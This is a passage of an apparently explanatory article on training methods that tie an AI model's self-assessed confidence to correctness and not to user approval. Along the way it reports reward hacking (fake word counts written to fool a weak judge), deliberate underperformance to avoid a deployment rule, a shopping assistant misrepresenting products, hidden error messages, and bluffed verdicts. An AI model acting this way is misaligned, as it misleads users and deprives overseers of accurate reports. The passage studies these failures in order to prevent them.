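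Researchers would also need to vary the user and the tone while keeping the content of the answer fixed. They could give the same answer about retirement savings to someone who has said they expect to run out of money and to someone who is sure they won't, or present the same figures bluntly in one version and with hedges in another. A predictor that estimates correctness should give every version the same score, because all of them are equally correct. If the satisfaction-trained predictor's score changes with the user or the tone, the size of the change measures how much the score depends on something other than whether the answer is right.

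That comparison would show what a predictor learns from each label, but only a second stage could test whether training erases the model's knowledge of when it is wrong. Researchers would make two copies of the answering model and train each to answer or decline, rewarding one for correctness and the other for satisfaction. Declining would receive the same fixed reward in both. Before training, they would fit a probe for correctness on the original model. Afterwards, they would apply that probe unchanged to both copies and also fit a new probe to each. They would also make each copy attempt the questions it had declined, because training might have changed its ability to answer them.

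If both the old and the new probes failed on the satisfaction-trained copy but worked on the other, that would be good evidence of erasure. If the probes still worked but the copy's declines no longer matched their readings, the researchers could compare declines across users. If the declines were equally badly placed for all users, that would indicate disconnection. If the copy declined the retirement question for the optimist but answered it for the pessimist, and the probe gave the same reading both times, the copy would be relying on a second estimate. The researchers could then test that conclusion by steering the model's activity towards "this user will be pleased", which should make it answer the optimist as well.

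## Training designs that keep the prediction tied to correctness

Developers can act before anyone runs that experiment. Several training methods base a model's estimate of its own failures on checked answers, but they need different amounts of checking and miss different mistakes.

### Scoring stated confidence against the answer key

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and gave it the reward

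z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose "1931" has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 90% confidence then earns −0.27 on average, stating 50% earns 0.05, and stating zero earns nothing. The true figure, 30%, earns 0.09, which is the most the model can get for that answer.

An honest model whose answer is right with probability c scores c − c(1 − c), or c², on average. This score rises with c, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. This requires both parts of the reward. If the model were scored only on its confidence, an honest "1931, 30% sure" would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% would score zero. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even when right answers get a point, because the penalty has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever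 the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The model's stated probability, q, is tied to correctness only through the label z. If z recorded a thumbs-up instead of correctness, the model would do best to state its chance of pleasing the user.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared their reward with ordinary training, and with ordinary training plus a separate classifier that predicts whether each answer is right.

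| Results on the training task / on six other question sets | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| The same model with a separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The new reward made the confidence scores useful with little loss of accuracy. But the model wrote 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, mostly to discuss its uncertainty. Without that discussion, it wrote 113, and its calibration error was 0.09. In a separate experiment on maths, the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question.

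The drop in accuracy can be larger. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, applied the same reward to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 52.1% on maths, compared with 59.5% after ordinary training. Their version, which also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) fixed the answer before rewarding the confidence, so the model couldn't improve its score by answering badly. This made a logarithmic penalty safe. On trivia, Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The skill only partly transferred to other subjects. The AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical exam questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on commonsense questions, where calibration didn't improve. A probe trained on the same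 trivia labels did worse on both, with an AUC of about 0.55.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested two methods from Leng's group, which adjust an RLHF reward so that it no longer gives higher scores to bad answers for confident wording. On the trivia questions, their AUCs were only 0.53 and 0.54. Scoring confidence directly against the answer key worked far better than correcting a reward based on approval.

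### Asking for the rating after the outcome

When there is no answer key, developers can wait to ask for ratings until users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the shopping assistant that claimed features missing from its product table, tested this idea. A 70-billion-parameter model played customers who talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. In the ordinary version, the simulated customer compared the conversations straight away, while in the hindsight version it first learned whether the product met its needs. The simulator determines this outcome without regard to what the assistant promised, so a false promise can't improve it.

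Two hundred people then shopped with one of the resulting assistants across ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher scores the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
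|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished an assistant that harmed its customers on average from one that helped them. Ratings given after customers learned the outcome showed the difference, because p, the chance that a user discovers an error before rating, rose to nearly one for everyone who bought something. Customers who didn't buy learned nothing new, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would still not have known about the error.

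The training used only simulated customers, and Liang and colleagues expect the method to need changes when consequences unfold over many steps. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to mislead, since the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome. This is a good defence against deception but not against honest mistakes. If the simulator also gives the wrong year, 1931, for the bridge's opening, it will rate the answer as having worked out well.

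### Training against a listener who might be fooled

A model can also learn how people react without treating their approval as the goal. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) sampled ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions and checked them against the answer key. A second model, acting as a listener, accepted or rejected each reply. The listener could not see the answer itself, so it had to judge by wording and tone.

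They used DPO to train the answering model on this order of preference:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Acceptance alone therefore earns nothing, and sounding convincing pays only when the answer is right.

In a small test, five people judged answers to trivia questions they didn't know. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral 7B model and 17 from the trained model, or 47% fewer. They accepted nearly the same number of right answers, 31 from the original and 30 from the trained model. These counts imply that a, the acceptance rate for right answers, went from 0.84 to 0.81, while b, the rate for all other replies, fell from 0.76 to 0.41. The difference grew from 0.08 to 0.40. In the flawed experiment by Wen's group, training on approval alone shrank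 this difference. If these results hold more widely, this kind of training would also make later user reactions better labels.

A simulated listener's confidence predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.54 for the original model, 0.58 after training on correctness alone, and 0.74 after training with the listener. The model trained with the listener also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from less than 1%, although no training example showed it declining. These refusals weren't random, since the original model was less accurate on the same questions. But the listener accepted a smaller share of the right answers, 55% instead of 76%, partly because the model no longer made lucky guesses.

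The method needs an answer key for every training question and a listener model that responds as real users do. If the listener model accepted hedged answers more often than users do, the trained model would learn the wrong tone.

### Rewarding the admission separately

A model is more likely to admit a failure if the admission doesn't lower its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

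OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. The judge became less accurate at assessing the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking earns more reward on average. A false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that confesses can point to the exact trick it used, which is easy to check, so an honest confession should succeed more than half the time. The argument depends on honest confessions succeeding more often than false denials.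 If a judge believed 95% of false denials and understood only 90% of honest confessions, denial would earn more reward.

Confessions are useful for failures that the model has already noticed, such as the booking assistant's hidden error message or Cursor's deliberately broken tool calls. They are much less useful for the bridge question, where the model believes a wrong date. Nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't recognized. A confession can bring what a model reports in line with what it knows, but it can't supply missing knowledge. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer truthfully about the objectives on its list and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

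A later training run made the model more likely to admit actual misbehaviour and had little effect when it had behaved well. The model appeared to do worse in one test. It admitted giving wrong answers, but often didn't admit that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored highly.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The rate was at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A gate that relied on the Llama model's admissions would block good answers.

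OpenAI trained the same weights to produce both the answers and the confessions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

### Predicting both outcomes and auditing a sample

Developers who already have millions of user reactions can still use them. They can train a predictor with two outputs, one for the chance that the answer is correct and one for the chance that the user is satisfied, and have staff check a small random sample of answers. The following is derived from the earlier invented example, not from an experiment.

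Suppose staff check 200 answers to each of the three kinds of request, and every user who received one of those answers says whether they were satisfied. On average, the counts would be as follows.

| Request | Right, satisfied | Right, dissatisfied | Wrong, satisfied | Wrong, dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question | 72 | 8 | 102 | 18 |
| Code the user runs at once | 135 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
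| Unwelcome truth about savings | 95 | 95 | 8 | 2 |

For the dosage question, 80 of the 200 answers were right. Of the 80 people who got right answers, 72 were satisfied, so a is 0.90. Of the 120 who got wrong answers, 102 were satisfied, so b is 0.85. The measured accuracy is 40%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure is almost certainly below the gate's 60% threshold. The gate now declines the dosage question and answers the savings question, correcting both of the satisfaction gate's mistakes.

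Putting these estimates into the earlier formula, (s − b)/(a − b), is a risky way to calculate c, because a small error in b can change the result a lot. With s at 0.87, a sample that gave b as 0.83 would put the accuracy of the dosage answers at 57%, and one that gave 0.86 would put it at 25%. It is safer to count how often satisfied and dissatisfied users had right answers. For code, 96% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users did. If the full log shows that 70% of users were satisfied, accuracy is 0.96 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 75%.

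Using the log this way reduces the number of answers that staff must check. If the log gives s almost exactly, the proportion saved is

c(1 − c)(a − b)² / (s(1 − s)),

which is the squared correlation between satisfaction and correctness. For code this is 57%, so 86 checked answers give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the log. For the dosage question the saving is 0.5%, and for the savings question 1.7%. Satisfaction data therefore save the most checking where users notice mistakes, and almost none where the satisfaction gate went wrong.

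The satisfaction output is still useful. The share of requests that would leave a user satisfied with a wrong answer, b(1 − c), is 51% for the dosage question, 4% for the savings question and 2.5% for the code. A developer with a limited budget could assign more staff to check answers to questions like the dosage one, since users won't report those errors. For the savings question, the low satisfaction score is a reason to explain the answer more carefully or kindly, but not to withhold it.

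Real requests aren't sorted into the three kinds, so the correctness output has to generalize from the checked examples, which may not include a rare kind of request. The checked sample must include requests that the gate would block, and it needs to be renewed whenever the model changes, because a, b and c may all change too.

### When the user is the authority

Some requests, such as the condolence letter, have no reference answer to check against. If annotators labelled responses to these requests "correct" or "incorrect", the predictor would learn only what annotators like.

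Search engines have long had this problem, since a page's relevance depends on what the searcher wanted. Thomas and Craswell (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, say that relevance labels would ideally come from real searchers but are hard to collect that way at scale. At Microsoft, they chose a language model and prompt that agreed with a small set of careful feedback from searchers, then used the model to produce labels in bulk. This is an audit in the opposite direction, with users' judgments as the standard and other people's labels as the approximation. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected the model's accuracy unpredictably, so they still needed the searchers' feedback to check it.

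### Errors and gaps in answer keys

Correctness labels are often wrong too. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, which found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. A predictor trained on MMLU's answer key would learn to predict whether an answer matches the key, so on virology it could mark a correct answer as a likely failure.

Such errors can be corrected if someone can look at the question again. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies programs that identify which meaning of a word is used in a sentence. The accuracy of the standard trained systems had stayed between 79% and 83% for a decade. When the researchers relabelled the training data with a frontier model and retrained three of these systems, changing nothing else, accuracy rose by several points on test data they had not relabelled. Rechecking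 can't correct a thumbs-up for "1931" in the same way, because the user really was satisfied.

Gaps are harder to repair than errors because some answers can be checked in only one direction. *Honesty Is a Race* studies models that must say whether a program has a bug. A model can prove that a bug exists by supplying an input that makes the program fail, but passing tests can't prove that a program is correct. If the model is rewarded for an unchecked answer of "correct", it can earn that reward by calling a buggy program correct. Suppose 70% of the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed. The reward for a successful demonstration must then be more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Otherwise, the model does better by calling the buggy program correct.

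Rewarding demonstrations far above the break-even amount causes the opposite mistake. At three times that amount, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. In a related experiment on logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still recover the right verdict from inside a model that had learned to bluff. Rewards based on correctness can therefore also lead a model to report a different verdict from the one it represents internally, if they leave one answer unchecked.

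### Choosing a label for each decision

The right label depends on what the system is deciding and who can tell whether the decision was good.

| Decision | Suitable label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer a question about a date or a dosage | Correctness, from a reference or an audit | Users rarely notice an error before they rate |
| Whether to hand over code | Tests, plus the user's reaction after running it | Tests miss a team's conventions, and users miss hidden bugs |
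| Whether to interrupt a programmer with a suggestion | Acceptance, with a penalty for bugs found later | An unwanted suggestion costs time even if it is right |
| Whether to recommend a product or a travel plan | Satisfaction after the purchase or the trip | The user's goals define success, but the outcome comes later |
| How long, formal or gentle a reply should be | Satisfaction | The user is the best judge |
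| Whether to tell the user that a task failed | A self-report, rewarded for honesty and checked against the system's logs | Users punish the admission |

Many requests need more than one label. The family can best judge whether a condolence letter sounds right, but if the letter mentions the year of a wedding, someone has to check the date. A predictor that gives the whole letter a single score would combine these two judgments, and a warm tone could hide a wrong year. With separate scores, the assistant could write the letter and leave the year blank for the user to fill in when it predicts it would get the year wrong.
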